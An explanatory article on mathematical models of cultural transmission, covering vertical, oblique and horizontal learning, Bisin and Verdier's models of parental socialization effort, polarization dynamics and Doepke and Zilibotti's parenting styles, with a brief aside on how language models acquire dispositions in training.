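# Cultural transmission models: how parents and societies shape their successors' values

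## Who passes values on to whom, and the simplest model of it

Cultural transmission models are mathematical descriptions of how values, beliefs and practices pass from one generation to the next through learning rather than genes. They mostly describe ordinary family life. Among the BaYaka, foragers who live along the Motaba river in the Republic of the Congo, anyone may ask for a share of what another person has, and the other person must give it. Children start learning this at supper. Mothers show them how to divide the meal into portions, and women then send them to deliver the plates to particular people in the community (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026, *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*).

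BaYaka children also learn to share from people other than their mothers. Adults denounce selfishness in public speeches and act it out in satirical performances, and children at play give one another tiny portions of food, as adults do. Lew-Levy and colleagues also had children and adults in two villages choose between taking two candies for themselves and taking one while an anonymous person got the other. The children acquired their community's sharing norms in middle childhood.

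### Three routes

The duty to share is a cultural trait: a value, preference, belief or practice that a person learns from others. *Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2024) gives the standard names for the ways people learn such traits. Vertical transmission is learning from one's parents, as at the BaYaka supper. Oblique transmission is learning from other people of the parents' generation, such as a teacher, a priest or the adult giving the speech. Horizontal transmission is learning from one's own generation, as when children share food in play. People inherit genes only from their parents, which is one reason culture can change so much faster than genes.

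None of these words implies deliberate teaching. Most of the BaYaka adults whom Lew-Levy and colleagues interviewed said they had learned to share by watching and imitating, while their neighbors the Bandongo, who fish and farm, mostly remembered being instructed. Transmission is vertical whether a BaYaka child copies a father who isn't trying to teach or a Bandongo father instructs his child.

Real generations overlap, so the line between oblique and horizontal transmission is partly a convenience. A girl of eight learning from a cousin of nineteen could count as either. *Model 6*, a tutorial on simulating cultural change, acknowledges this but keeps the generations separate for simplicity. It gives smoking as an example of the routes working against each other, with parents pressing children not to start and friends pressing them to start.

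The mix of routes varies by society and age. According to *The life history of learning*, field research in central Africa found that Aka hunter-gatherer children learned mainly from their parents, especially before age 12, whereas the children of neighboring small-scale farmers turned to peers and other adults much earlier. *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge* reports counts from southern Ethiopia, where researchers watched each child for two hours and sorted every act of learning by route. Children of the Nyangatom, who herd livestock and rank people by age, learned more from parents and other adults than children of the more egalitarian Koygu did. Researchers are more likely to see a child learn a skill than adopt a value in two hours, so these counts are at best a rough guide to how values are passed on.

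### Where the models came from

In 1973 the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, both at Stanford, published two of the first mathematical models of cultural transmission, prompted by public claims that genes determine intelligence (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024, *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*). If children learn from their parents, relatives will resemble each other partly for non-genetic reasons, so anyone who estimates heritability from family resemblance also needs a theory of that learning. The earlier model already combined learning from a parent with learning from the wider group.

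Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), turned this into a general theory, borrowing mutation, selection and random drift from biology. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the human ecologist Peter Richerson began publishing their own models in 1978. Their book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) gave more attention to the learner's psychology, such as a possible tendency to favor whatever the majority does.

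Economists took up the subject later, having usually treated people's preferences as given. In *Cultural Evolution in Economics*, Schulz, Nunn and Henrich describe a growing willingness among economists to treat preferences and beliefs as products of culture. Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier wrote the founding papers in economics, above all *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001). They kept the geneticists' framework but changed how the transmission rate is set. In the evolutionary models, the modeler specifies how often parents succeed in passing on a trait. Boyd and Richerson let that rate vary with how common the trait is, but according to a rule rather than anyone's decision. In the economic models, parents choose how much effort to spend on making their children resemble them, and the rate follows from that choice.

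In *Economic Models of Cultural Transmission*, Bisin and Verdier (2025) say the two traditions share one basic model but take "conceptually very different" approaches. The difference matters when circumstances change. If a congregation shrinks by half, parents with a fixed rate of transmission keep passing on their values at that rate, while parents who choose their effort may change it.

### The two-trait model with fixed rates

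In the shared model, as set out in Bisin and Verdier's *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (2023), every adult holds one of two traits, a or b, and q is the share of adults who hold a. Each adult has one child, so the population stays the same size. Children start out with neither trait. The child of an a-parent takes the parent's trait with probability τa. Otherwise, the child copies a random adult from the parents' generation, who holds a with probability q. Children of b-parents go through the same two steps, with τb in place of τa.

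An a-parent's child therefore ends up with a in one of two ways, through the parent or through a lucky draw afterwards:

τa + (1 − τa)q

A b-parent's child ends up with a only if the parent fails and the random adult happens to hold a:

(1 − τb)q

A share q of children have a-parents and a share 1 − q have b-parents, so the share of a in the next generation, q′, is

q′ = q[τa + (1 − τa)q] + (1 − q)(1 − τb)q

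Multiply this out and the terms without a τ add up to q² + q(1 − q), which is just q. What remains is

**q′ = q + q(1 − q)(τa − τb)**

Copying random adults does not change the shares by itself, because each trait gets copied in proportion to its numbers. The shares change only when the two parental rates differ. The factor q(1 − q) is the probability that the parent holds a and the random adult holds b, and also the probability of the reverse. The parent's success matters only in these two cases, because when the two adults share a trait, the child gets it either way. This equation is a form of the replicator dynamics, which biologists use to describe how a fitter variant spreads through a population, so Bisin and Verdier interpret τa − τb as the relative cultural fitness of trait a.

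Suppose 100 of 1,000 one-child families hold trait a and the rest hold b (q = 0.1), with τa = 0.2 and τb = 0.3. Of the 100 children with a-parents, 20 adopt a directly from their parents. The other 80 copy random adults, and 8 of them adopt a. Of the 900 children with b-parents, 270 adopt b directly. The other 630 copy random adults, and 63 of them adopt a. The next generation therefore has 20 + 8 + 63 = 91 holders of a. Most of them have b-parents, but the minority still shrinks because 72 children of a-parents adopt b and only 63 children of b-parents adopt a.

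Repeating the calculation gives this:

| Generation | Share holding trait a |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 3.8% |
| 20 | 1.3% |

The share of adults with trait a keeps falling toward zero, even if they start as the majority. With the same two rates, a starting share of 90 percent would fall to 10 percent in about 44 generations and then follow the column above. If the rates are equal, the share stays at its starting value. With more than two traits, the one with the highest rate eventually replaces all the others.

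Some of the simplifications, such as giving each child one parent, matter less than they seem to. In the two-parent version in *Model 6*, a child whose parents agree always takes their trait, and a child whose parents differ takes trait A with probability ½ + s/2, where s measures A's advantage. If couples form at random and p is the share of A, the next generation's share is p + p(1 − p)s, which is the same equation with s replacing the difference in rates. If people only marry others who share their trait, no child has parents who differ, and A's share stays the same however large s is.

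The assumption of a very large population matters more, because it lets the model use probabilities in place of actual numbers of children. In a village of fifty, luck in who copies whom (random drift) could eliminate a trait even if it had the better transmission rate.

### Why minorities are a puzzle

Bisin and Verdier (2008), in *Cultural Transmission*, draw two predictions from the equation. The trait with the weaker parental transmission disappears completely, and smaller minorities assimilate faster. The second prediction holds for the share of members lost. With the rates above, a minority that makes up 10 percent of the population loses 9 percent of its members in a generation, while one that makes up 40 percent loses 6 percent, which is more people.

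Neither prediction fits the historical record well. Until the 1960s, many social scientists expected immigrants to the United States to assimilate quickly into a "melting pot", but they did not. Observers of New York's Jewish communities in the 1970s wrote of a cultural renaissance. Bisin and Verdier add the examples of Basques, Catalans, Corsicans, Irish Catholics and the Quebecois, who remained strongly attached to their languages and customs in states that did not recognize them as distinct.

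For any single group, this is weaker evidence against the model than it might seem. If the two rates differ by only 0.01, a minority of 10 percent still makes up about 9.1 percent of the population after ten generations, or some 250 years, and census data could not establish whether it was disappearing. But lasting coexistence requires the two rates to be equal, and nothing in the model pushes them toward equality. A minority eventually disappears if its rate is lower and absorbs everyone else if its rate is higher. It is hard to believe that so many peoples in such different circumstances all ended up close to equal rates by accident.

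The evolutionary modelers knew that the bare equation's predictions were too extreme. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman softened them by adding mutation, migration and learning among peers, and Boyd and Richerson let the rates depend on how common each trait is. Bisin and Verdier argue that minority parents try harder to pass on their trait, which would push the rates toward each other, so they wouldn't have to match by coincidence.

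### Traits that blend

Many values come in degrees. People are more or less devout or willing to share, and a child may well settle somewhere between a strict parent and a lax neighborhood. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's chapter on such continuous traits opens with the old biological idea of "blending" inheritance.

In the version that Bisin and Verdier present in their 2023 survey, each family line has a trait of some strength R, and the child's value moves from the parent's toward O, a weighted average of the role models around the child. Counted in whole generations, this is

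R′ = τR + (1 − τ)O

where τ is now the weight of the parent in the mixture and no longer a probability.

Suppose two families score 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale of religious devotion, and each child's score is midway between the parent's score and the average of the two families. The average is 5, so the children score 3.5 and 6.5, and the grandchildren 4.25 and 5.75. The gap halves each generation. A heavier parental weight only slows this down. With a parental weight of τ = 0.9, the initial gap of 6 points shrinks to about 2 points after ten generations and continues to close.

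Values still converge when the families give parents different weights. Suppose the family at 2 gives parents a weight of 0.9 and the family at 8 gives them 0.5. Both lines approach 3. The first family's higher weight pulls the common value closer to its own starting value, but its descendants still move from 2 toward 3.

So fixed rates also lead to uniformity when values blend. Everyone ends up at a compromise that perhaps nobody held at the beginning, whereas in the two-trait model one trait completely replaces the other. This result requires every family to influence every other, at least through intermediaries. Two communities that never learn from each other will each settle on its own value.

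### How a language model acquires its dispositions

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also gets its dispositions from what others have produced. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text, much of it by human authors, through a neural network and adjust the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The values of all those authors influence the model, which can then continue a sermon or a threat about equally well. Post-training then pushes the model toward the developer's aims. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as the kind of answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, human raters or an automatic grader score them, and the training procedure shifts the weights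 toward whatever scored well. At either stage, some of the training material may be synthetic data, which comes from another AI model instead of from people. Training a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model is called distillation. A chain of models in which each produces training data for the next is called a model lineage.

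## How parents decide how much effort to put into passing on their values

If transmission rates are fixed, two groups can coexist permanently only if their rates happen to be equal. In 2001 Bisin and Verdier removed this condition by letting parents choose τ, the probability that they pass on their trait directly. To raise τ, parents must spend time with the child, pay school fees, or move to a neighborhood where others think as they do. A child whose parents fail to pass on their trait still copies a random adult.

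### Why parents want children like themselves

Bisin and Verdier explain why parents put effort into passing on their values by assuming imperfect empathy, which means that parents care about their children but judge the children's choices by the parents' own preferences. Suppose a devout mother has a son who grows up secular and takes a well-paid job that requires work on the Sabbath. She could foresee that he would take it and be content with it, and she may even be glad of the salary. But by her own standards, he has still chosen worse than a devout son would have.

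In symbols, an adult with trait a makes the choice xa that is best by the utility function ua, and an adult with trait b makes the choice xb that is best by ub. An a-parent values an a-child at ua(xa) and a b-child at ua(xb). The first value is larger, because xa is by definition the best choice by ua. The difference is the parent's cultural intolerance:

ΔVa = ua(xa) − ua(xb)

"Cultural intolerance" measures only what parents lose if their own child takes up the other trait. It doesn't imply hostility toward neighbors who hold that trait.

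An older economic approach, which George Stigler and Gary Becker made famous, assumes that everyone has the same underlying preferences. Bisin and Verdier (2010), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, object that such models cannot explain why so many parents work to keep their children out of a dominant culture. But they offer little direct evidence for imperfect empathy. They cite a survey that asked Americans to pick the most desirable qualities in a child. Only honesty was named more often than obedience, which ranked above self-control and success. Parents might value obedience because they want their own standards to prevail, or because they think obedient children come to less harm.

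Natural selection can favor parents who pass on their own trait, even if children do better with whichever trait suits their times. Bisin and Verdier (2001) give an example in *Agents with imperfect empathy may survive natural selection*. The world switches between two states, each favoring a different trait. Flexible parents always give their child the favored trait, while stubborn parents always pass on their own. Suppose a child with the favored trait has 8 surviving children and a child with the other trait has 4, but giving a child a trait different from the parent's reduces that number by 3. If the world switches every generation, flexible parents must change their child's trait every time, so their family multiplies by 5 each generation. A stubborn family alternates between multiplying by 8 and by 4, which is equivalent to multiplying by about 5.7 each generation (the square root of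 32), so it eventually outnumbers the flexible one.

With these numbers, the stubborn family wins only if the environment switches in more than about 74 percent of generations, and the threshold is above 50 percent for any choice of numbers. Few environments switch that often. The example shows that imperfect empathy could survive natural selection, but it does little to explain why real parents have it.

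### The choice of effort

Let q again be the share of adults with trait a. An a-parent with effort τ gets an a-child with probability τ + (1 − τ)q. The usual assumption about cost is τ²/2, so that the first bit of effort costs almost nothing and each further bit costs more than the last. Leaving out what the parent gets from any child at all, the parent chooses τ to maximize

[τ + (1 − τ)q]ΔVa − τ²/2

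A small increase in τ brings a benefit of (1 − q)ΔVa per unit and a cost of τ per unit. The parent stops where the two are equal. A b-parent reasons in the same way, with q in place of 1 − q:

**τa = (1 − q)ΔVa  and  τb = qΔVb**

The factor 1 − q is the probability that the child would otherwise get the other trait from a random adult, the only case where an a-parent's effort matters.

In the two-trait model, the shares stop changing when the two rates are equal. Setting (1 − q)ΔVa equal to qΔVb gives

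**q\* = ΔVa / (ΔVa + ΔVb)**

Suppose a-parents have an intolerance of 0.6 and b-parents 0.3. Then q\* is 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds.

| Share holding a | Effort of a-parents | Effort of b-parents | Share holding a in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.03 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 53.8% |
| 66.7% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 66.7% |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.27 | 88.1% |

When 10 percent of the population holds trait a, parents with the trait work eighteen times as hard to pass on their values as parents in the majority. Their share grows to 41 percent after five generations and 59 percent after ten. Parents with a make less effort when the trait is common, and a share that starts at 90 percent falls to 72 percent after ten generations. In both cases, the share moves toward two-thirds.

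### Why minorities persist, and why they stay small

Parents make less effort the more common their trait is, and none once everyone has it, a pattern Bisin and Verdier call cultural substitution. Majority parents can rely on society to pass on their trait, while minority parents have to do it themselves. The result does not depend on the quadratic cost. As q rises from 0 to 1, the effort of a-parents falls to zero and that of b-parents rises from zero, so the two curves cross exactly once. Below the crossing a-parents make more effort, and above it b-parents do, so the shares move toward the crossing from either side.

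This explains why a minority does not vanish, but it explains less well why a minority stays small. The a-group in the table would grow into a majority, whereas the Basques and the Corsicans have remained minorities in Spain and France. Under the formula, a minority settles at 2 percent of the population only if its parents care one forty-ninth as much as majority parents about having like-minded children. That seems backwards for groups famous for their attachment to their ways, and estimates from American marriages put the intolerance of Jewish parents at about four times that of any other religious group. A possible explanation is that minorities find it harder to pass on their trait, since the formula depends on intolerance relative to the cost of effort. Bisin and Verdier allow for this but do not say how much harder it would have to be.

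### When it takes a village

Cultural substitution can also fail, as in Bisin and Verdier's example "It takes a village to raise a child". The child first meets the parent and one random adult together, and takes the parent's trait at this stage only if the parent's effort succeeds and the adult holds the same trait. Otherwise the child copies a second random adult.

For an a-parent, effort now pays off only if the first adult holds a (probability q) and the second would have held b (probability 1 − q). The best effort is therefore q(1 − q)ΔVa. Direct transmission also requires the first adult to agree, so it happens with probability q²(1 − q)ΔVa. For b-parents the corresponding probability is q(1 − q)²ΔVb. Trait a spreads if the first of these is larger, which is the case when

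q > ΔVb / (ΔVa + ΔVb)

With intolerances of 0.6 for a and 0.3 for b, a takes over the whole population if its share q is above the threshold of one-third and dies out if it is below. At q = 0.1, a-parents still try twice as hard as b-parents (0.054 against 0.027), but they succeed directly in only 0.5 percent of cases, against 2.4 percent for b-parents, because the first adult rarely agrees with them. Greater intolerance still helps a group by lowering the share it needs to take over.

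Bisin and Verdier call this cultural complementarity, because society's support makes a parent's effort more effective. Their example also contains some substitution, since a group's rate of direct transmission starts to fall once the group exceeds two-thirds of the population. By then, the other group is too weak to benefit.

It would be hard to tell from a few decades of data which of the two cases a society is in, because in the village example a 10 percent minority shrinks only to 9.8 percent in a generation. A minority language may be a case of complementarity, since a child has little use for words that nobody outside the home understands. But parents may be able to choose the people around their child. In another of Bisin and Verdier's examples ("Do not talk to strangers"), the child meets the parent and someone from a restricted circle of neighbors and teachers, and parents put effort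 into filling that circle with people like themselves. Minority parents then put more effort into both the circle and their own teaching, and both traits survive.

### Whether the effort is wasted

At the stable mixture of two-thirds, every parent makes an effort of 0.2 and the shares stay where they are. They would also stay there if nobody made any effort. Bisin and Verdier use this to prove that parents make too much effort. Effort affects the shares only through the difference between τa and τb. So when both are positive, subtracting the smaller from each would leave society on the same path with less effort. By this reasoning, the efficient policy would forbid direct socialization by whichever group is above its long-run share and reduce the other group's effort by the same amount.

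In the table row where each trait has half the population, the cut lowers effort from 0.30 to 0.15 among parents with trait a and from 0.15 to 0 among the others. The next generation is 53.8 percent a with or without the cut, and both groups save effort.

The proof counts only these savings. But parents in this model make an effort in order to have a child like themselves, and the cut makes such a child less likely. The probability falls from 65 to 57.5 percent for a-parents and from 57.5 to 50 percent for b-parents. With this loss included, the net payoff drops from 0.345 to 0.334 for a-parents and from 0.161 to 0.150 for b-parents, so both groups are worse off.

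The same would happen with any other numbers. The random adult comes from the parents' own generation, whose traits are already settled, so one family's effort doesn't affect what another family's child becomes. Each parent has already chosen the best effort for the existing shares, and any forced change makes that parent worse off. The effort is pure waste only to an observer who cares how many people hold each value but not whether children resemble their parents. The calculation leaves out what the children think of being shaped.

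If parents also cared about their grandchildren's values, some of their effort could be wasted. Today's children are the adults whom the grandchildren will copy, so effort by parents with trait *a* lowers the chance that parents with trait *b* will have grandchildren with trait *b*. The *b* parents might respond by making more effort of their own. *Multigenerational Transmission of Culture* models parents who also care how their grandchildren are raised, and notes that all earlier work had left such concerns out.

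### Effort compared with family size

Values can also spread because the people who hold them have more children. Bisin and Verdier first consider two groups that differ only in family size, with the same fixed τ for both. The group with larger families takes over completely. Family size has this effect only because parents can pass their values directly to their children. If every child copied a random adult instead (τ = 0), the groups' shares would not change, because having more children would not make a group's adults more likely to be copied.

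Suppose b-parents have twice as many children as a-parents. If both groups passed on their values at fixed and equal rates, a would disappear. When parents choose their effort, a survives, and the shares settle where the number of children per parent times the effort per child is the same for both groups. With intolerances of 0.6 for a and 0.3 for b, a's long-run share is one-half, compared with two-thirds when both groups have equally many children.

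The outcome changes again if parents decide how many children to have but cannot choose their effort. Majority parents value a child more, because it will probably share their trait, so they have more children and the majority grows. Unless one group has an overwhelming advantage, which trait prevails depends on the starting shares, as in the village. If parents choose both effort and family size, each extra child also needs effort of its own. Majority parents then have larger families but make less effort per child, and Bisin and Verdier prove that at least one stable mixture exists. This result is weaker than the one for effort alone, because only shares close to the mixture are guaranteed to return to it.

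### Why moderates can disappear

When there are more than two traits, a parent's effort is calculated by multiplying each other trait's share of the population by the parent's intolerance of that trait, then adding the results. Montgomery (2010), in *Intergenerational Cultural Transmission as an Evolutionary Game*, noticed that this gives the same equations as a standard model in evolutionary game theory, with traits as strategies and intolerances as payoffs, so economists could use that field's theorems.

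With two traits, any positive intolerance is enough for a group to survive, but this is not true with three. In the stable mixture of a and b above, all parents make an effort of 0.2. A tiny third group, surrounded by people unlike itself, makes an effort about equal to its full intolerance. If its intolerance is 0.15, the group shrinks and disappears, but if it is 0.25, the group grows to 11 percent of the population, with 63 percent for a and 26 percent for b. Bisin et al. (2009), in *Population dynamics of multiple-trait distributions*, likewise found that the more intolerant groups survive.

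In the models so far, each group is equally intolerant of all other traits. Wu and Zhang (2022), in *Polarization, antipathy, and political activism*, let intolerance grow with the distance between groups. Their population has a left, a center and a right. The center and each side have intolerance h toward each other. The left's intolerance of the right is αh and the right's intolerance of the left is βh, where α and β are both greater than 1.

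If the three groups start out equal in size and α and β are both 3, parents on the left and right make twice as much effort as those in the center. Left-wing parents fear having a right-wing child more than centrists fear any outcome for theirs. The center therefore shrinks. If only a few centrists remain in a society otherwise split evenly between left and right, their effort is h and everyone else's is αh/2, so the center survives if α is below 2 and disappears if α is 2 or more. At α = β = 1.5, the long-run shares are 40 percent left, 20 percent center and 40 percent right.

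In general, the center vanishes when (α − 1)(β − 1) ≥ 1, so extreme hostility on one side can be enough. With α = 5 and β = 1.5, for example, the center disappears, but the left ends up with 77 percent of the population, so the result is hardly polarization.

Cheung and Wu (2016), in *On The Transmission of Continuous Cultural Traits*, obtained a similar result for values anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. In a society split evenly between the two ends, if intolerance equals the square of the distance between two values, parents at either end make an effort of 0.5 and a lone parent in the middle makes an effort of 0.25, so the middle cannot spread. If intolerance instead equals the square root of the distance, the lone parent's effort is 0.71 and the middle grows. Cheung and Wu prove that the even split between the extremes is the only stable outcome whenever intolerance rises at a constant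 or increasing rate with distance, and that it is unstable when intolerance rises at a decreasing rate. The process never reaches an extreme that nobody held at the start, because children can only copy values that somebody already holds.

The child must also adopt one person's value whole. In models where children blend their parent's value with society's average, values converge even if parents choose their effort. *The dynamics of continuous cultural traits in social networks* (Buechel, Hellmann and Pichler, 2014) found that strong incentives for parents only slow this convergence. Whether a society ends up polarized or uniform may therefore depend on how children combine the values they see, and neither kind of model explains how they do this.

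Wu and Zhang offer their model as an explanation of American politics. They cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans with consistently liberal or consistently conservative views rose from 10 percent in 1994 to 23 percent in 2014. The share of Republicans with a very unfavorable view of the Democratic Party rose from 21 percent in 1994 to 58 percent in 2016. Twenty years is less than a generation, so parents' influence on children cannot explain much of these changes. Wu and Zhang also apply the same equations to adults who try to protect their own views, for instance by watching news that agrees with them. This interpretation fits the timescale better, but the equations were built for parents, and it is less clear that an adult who fails to resist outside influence would adopt a random stranger's politics.

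Wu and Zhang also ask where steeply rising intolerance comes from. Suppose each side contains angry and mild-tempered people, and children copy temper along with ideology. Angry parents make more effort, so their temper spreads within each side until the mild-tempered disappear. If the angry are intolerant enough of the other side, the center disappears as well. This follows from the assumption that intolerance drives effort, and it suggests that the basic model, which treats intolerance as fixed, leaves out a tendency for it to rise. As a remedy, Wu and Zhang propose increasing the center's dislike of the extremes through education or the media. The center survives if its dislike of the extremes is more than half as strong as the extremes' dislike of each other.

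### Choosing the neighborhood and the spouse

Children rarely meet a random sample of society. In *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission*, Bisin and Verdier (2026) let parents put effort into segregating their children to a degree s. This raises the chance that a child from group a meets an adult from the same group to s + (1 − s)q, where q is the group's share of the population. For a minority of 10 percent, s = 0.3 raises the chance from 10 to 37 percent. As long as segregation and teaching at home each make the other easier, parents do less of both as their group grows, and the population still settles into a stable mixture of groups.

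Social networks also affect whether diversity persists. According to the 2023 survey by Bisin and Verdier, it persists if people differ only in how many contacts they have. If people also prefer contacts who resemble them, an additional force pushes society toward uniformity. So it matters whether parents work to keep their group separate because it is small, or whether separation simply results from how people make friends.

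Assuming one parent per child leaves out the choice of a spouse. In a model from 2000 that Bisin and Verdier summarize, only couples who share a trait can pass it on directly, and mixed couples have to leave the outcome to chance. With the quadratic cost, marrying someone with the same trait is worth [(1 − q)ΔV]²/2. For people with an intolerance of 0.6, that is 0.146 when their group makes up 10 percent of the population and 0.002 when it makes up 90 percent. Members of small groups therefore have about eighty times as much to gain, and they will put more effort into looking for a spouse in a church or an ethnic club. This adds a second kind of cultural substitution. The assumption that mixed couples have no influence is extreme, but the argument holds as long as they have less than couples who share a trait.

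### Children who choose and parents who misjudge

Children have no say in the basic model, but in later models they decide how strongly to identify with the trait they received, after their parents have done what they can. If minority children feel more need to stand apart when the majority around them is larger, they identify more strongly in mixed neighborhoods than in segregated ones, which helps the minority persist. If they mainly want to fit in, living in a mixed neighborhood weakens their identity. Bisin and Verdier also describe a model by Giavazzi and colleagues in which parents care how useful a trait will be to the child at work. In that model, a minority may assimilate completely if the economic gains are large enough.

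The effort formula assumes that parents know q, but they act on their belief about it, which can be wrong. Bisin and Verdier report an extension by Della Lena and Panebianco in which such mistakes can make a minority trait disappear. With the earlier intolerances of 0.6 for a and 0.3 for b, suppose that b is very rare but everyone believes it makes up 40 percent of the population. The b-parents make an effort of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, less than the 0.30 they would make if they knew how rare b was. The a-parents make an effort of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, although they could safely have made almost none. Because b-parents make less effort than a-parents, b disappears. With these intolerances, this happens whenever people believe that b's share is above one-third.

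ΔV may depend on how common each trait is. A taste for an uncommon food is cheap to satisfy when few people compete for it, so parents with that taste have more reason to pass it on while it is rare. Bisin and Verdier call this strategic substitution, and it strengthens the tendency toward a stable mixture. Other traits become more useful as they spread. The 2010 survey describes a model of corruption by Hauk and Saez-Marti, in which employers can offer either a safe project or a more profitable one that a dishonest worker could exploit. If enough workers are honest, employers pay to find out which ones are and give them the more profitable projects, so honest parents have more to gain from raising honest children. Otherwise, employers give everyone the safe project and honesty earns nothing extra. Under certain assumptions, such a society can settle at either a low or a high level of corruption,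 even though parents' preferences are the same in both cases.

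## When parents shape children's values and when they restrict their choices

A mother who wants her son to study can teach him to care about studying, or she can take away his phone until he has finished. The models so far leave out the second method. They also give her a single motive, which is to have a child who lives by her standards. Doepke and Zilibotti (2017), in *Parenting with Style*, let her use either method and assume that she also cares how happy her son is by his own standards. In their model, the value she places on his life is

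**(1 − λ)Uchild + λUparent + βV**

Uchild is how much the child enjoys his youth, given his own preferences. Uparent is how much the parent values that same youth, given her adult preferences. V is the child's well-being as an adult, as he will judge it, and β is the weight of adulthood relative to youth. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how paternalistic the parent is. At λ = 1 the parent judges the child's youth with imperfect empathy, by her own preferences alone. Even then she accepts the grown child's judgment of his adult life, because Doepke and Zilibotti assume that parents and children mostly disagree about how to spend youth.

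The model's three parenting styles come from the psychologist Diana Baumrind. Permissive parents let children follow their own inclinations, authoritative parents try to change what the child wants, and authoritarian parents limit what the child can do. AI developers can similarly train values into a system or restrict its options.

### How the stakes decide the style

Suppose children choose what share x of their youth to spend studying. Studying reduces their enjoyment now and multiplies their adult income by 1 + Rx, where R is the return to effort. With the numbers that Doepke and Zilibotti use as an illustration, a child left alone picks the x that maximizes

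1.5√(1 − x) + 0.8√(1 + Rx)

The 1.5 represents the child's natural taste for immediate enjoyment, where an adult would use 1. An authoritative parent can lower the child's number toward 1, for example by making the child feel guilty about wasting time, but the child then enjoys youth less. The parent in this example is strongly paternalistic (λ = 0.95) and so gives this loss a weight of only 5 percent.

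| Return R | Studying if left alone | Studying the parent would like | Parent's choice | Resulting studying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | permissive | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 13% | permissive | 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 32% | authoritative | 26% |
| 3 | 28% | 53% | authoritative | 49% |

At R = 1, parent and child agree that studying isn't worth it. At R = 1.5 they disagree, but the parent would have to change the child's preferences a lot to get any studying, and the gain wouldn't justify it. The parent becomes authoritative when R passes about 1.7. (The published formula for this threshold gives 0.66, but at that return the child would study a negative amount.) Parents with λ of 0.75 or less never try to change the child's preferences in this example, however high the return.

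Restricting the child instead risks putting him in work that doesn't suit him. In the model, parents can supervise studying only if the child stays home and takes up the family occupation. A child who leaves always finds work that suits his talents, while a child who stays has an even chance of being badly suited to the family's work, which would make him a third less productive than a talented worker. But a child who stays also earns a premium for skills learned at home or for access to a guild. If parents and child agree about studying, parents keep the child home when this premium exceeds 21 percent. At R = 2, a premium of 19 percent is enough, because control also gets parents the amount of studying they want.

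Doepke and Zilibotti use these thresholds to interpret the history of child-rearing. Most preindustrial children worked on the family farm or in the family trade, so they gave up little by obeying their parents. Industry and schooling raised the value of finding one's own occupation, and authoritarian parenting declined. In the 1960s and 1970s, inequality was low and a degree brought a smaller advantage than it did later, which favored permissive parenting. Since the 1980s, the return to education has risen and parents have become more involved. American couples aged 25 to 34 with college degrees spent 16.6 hours a week on child care in 1975 and 30.5 hours in 2012.

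Inequality also affects how parents respond to their children's risk-taking. In a second version of the model, adolescents choose between a safe path and a thrilling gamble, such as taking drugs, that may leave them with a low income. As the gap between high and low incomes widens, less paternalistic parents also choose to make their children more cautious. When the gap is wide enough, the most paternalistic parents both instill caution and forbid smaller risks that a cautious child would still take. Doepke and Zilibotti use this combination of persuasion and monitoring to explain "helicopter parenting".

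### What the surveys measure

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries to choose up to five qualities that are especially important for children to learn at home. Doepke and Zilibotti classified anyone who chose obedience as authoritarian, anyone else who chose hard work as authoritative, and anyone left who chose independence or imagination as permissive. Of 66,632 respondents in long-standing members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 27 percent were authoritarian, 30 percent authoritative and 34 percent permissive.

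Doepke and Zilibotti compared these shares with the ratio of workers' earnings at the 90th percentile to those at the 10th. Across countries and survey rounds, the correlation was −0.63 for permissive parenting, 0.72 for authoritative parenting and 0.25 for authoritarian parenting. In one round, 10 percent of Swedes and 62 percent of Americans chose hard work. When the earnings ratio was higher by one, people were 2.7 times as likely to be authoritative rather than permissive. The figure was still 2.4 when they compared each country only with itself over time.

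That second figure is more persuasive, since Sweden and the United States differ in much besides inequality. But this association within countries disappeared when Doepke and Zilibotti added nine countries that joined the OECD after 1994. They present all these results as correlations.

The survey also doesn't quite match the model, because it asks which qualities people want in children, while the model describes how parents instill them. A father who chooses hard work may enforce it by restricting his child's choices, which would make him authoritarian in the model but authoritative in the data. The labels also depend on how answers are coded. When Doepke and Zilibotti counted "determination and perseverance" as authoritative along with hard work, the permissive share fell from about a third to 15 percent.

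### Restricting children to protect a faith

Some parents restrict their children to protect a belief. *A Stairway to Success* (Agostinelli, Doepke and colleagues, 2025) models families that are fervent, moderate or secular. Religious parents can keep children away from people with other beliefs, but children raised this way earn less because they are less independent.

Suppose a population has fervent, moderate and secular groups. Eighty percent of sheltered children keep their parents' faith, and 80 percent of children free to choose become secular. The rest divide equally between the other two groups. If all religious parents shelter their children, each group ends up with a third of the population. As independence becomes more valuable, sheltering sacrifices more of a child's income. Moderate parents give it up first, because they mind a child's loss of faith less. Once all moderate parents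 have stopped sheltering and fervent parents have not, the long-run shares are 33 percent fervent, 10 percent moderate and 57 percent secular.

In the survey's 2017 American data, Agostinelli and colleagues classify 38 percent of religious respondents as authoritarian, compared with 27 percent of other respondents. Across 64 countries, the figures are 59 and 47 percent. This fits the model, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that many religions teach obedience as a virtue.

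### Teaching a more extreme value than one's own

Parents who expect society to pull their descendants toward the average may compensate by behaving in ways further from it than they would like. In *Multigenerational Transmission of Culture*, a child's preference is a weighted average of the parent's behavior (weight α) and mainstream society's (weight 1 − α). The parent wants both herself and all her descendants to act on her own preference, and she gives each generation δ times as much weight as the one before.

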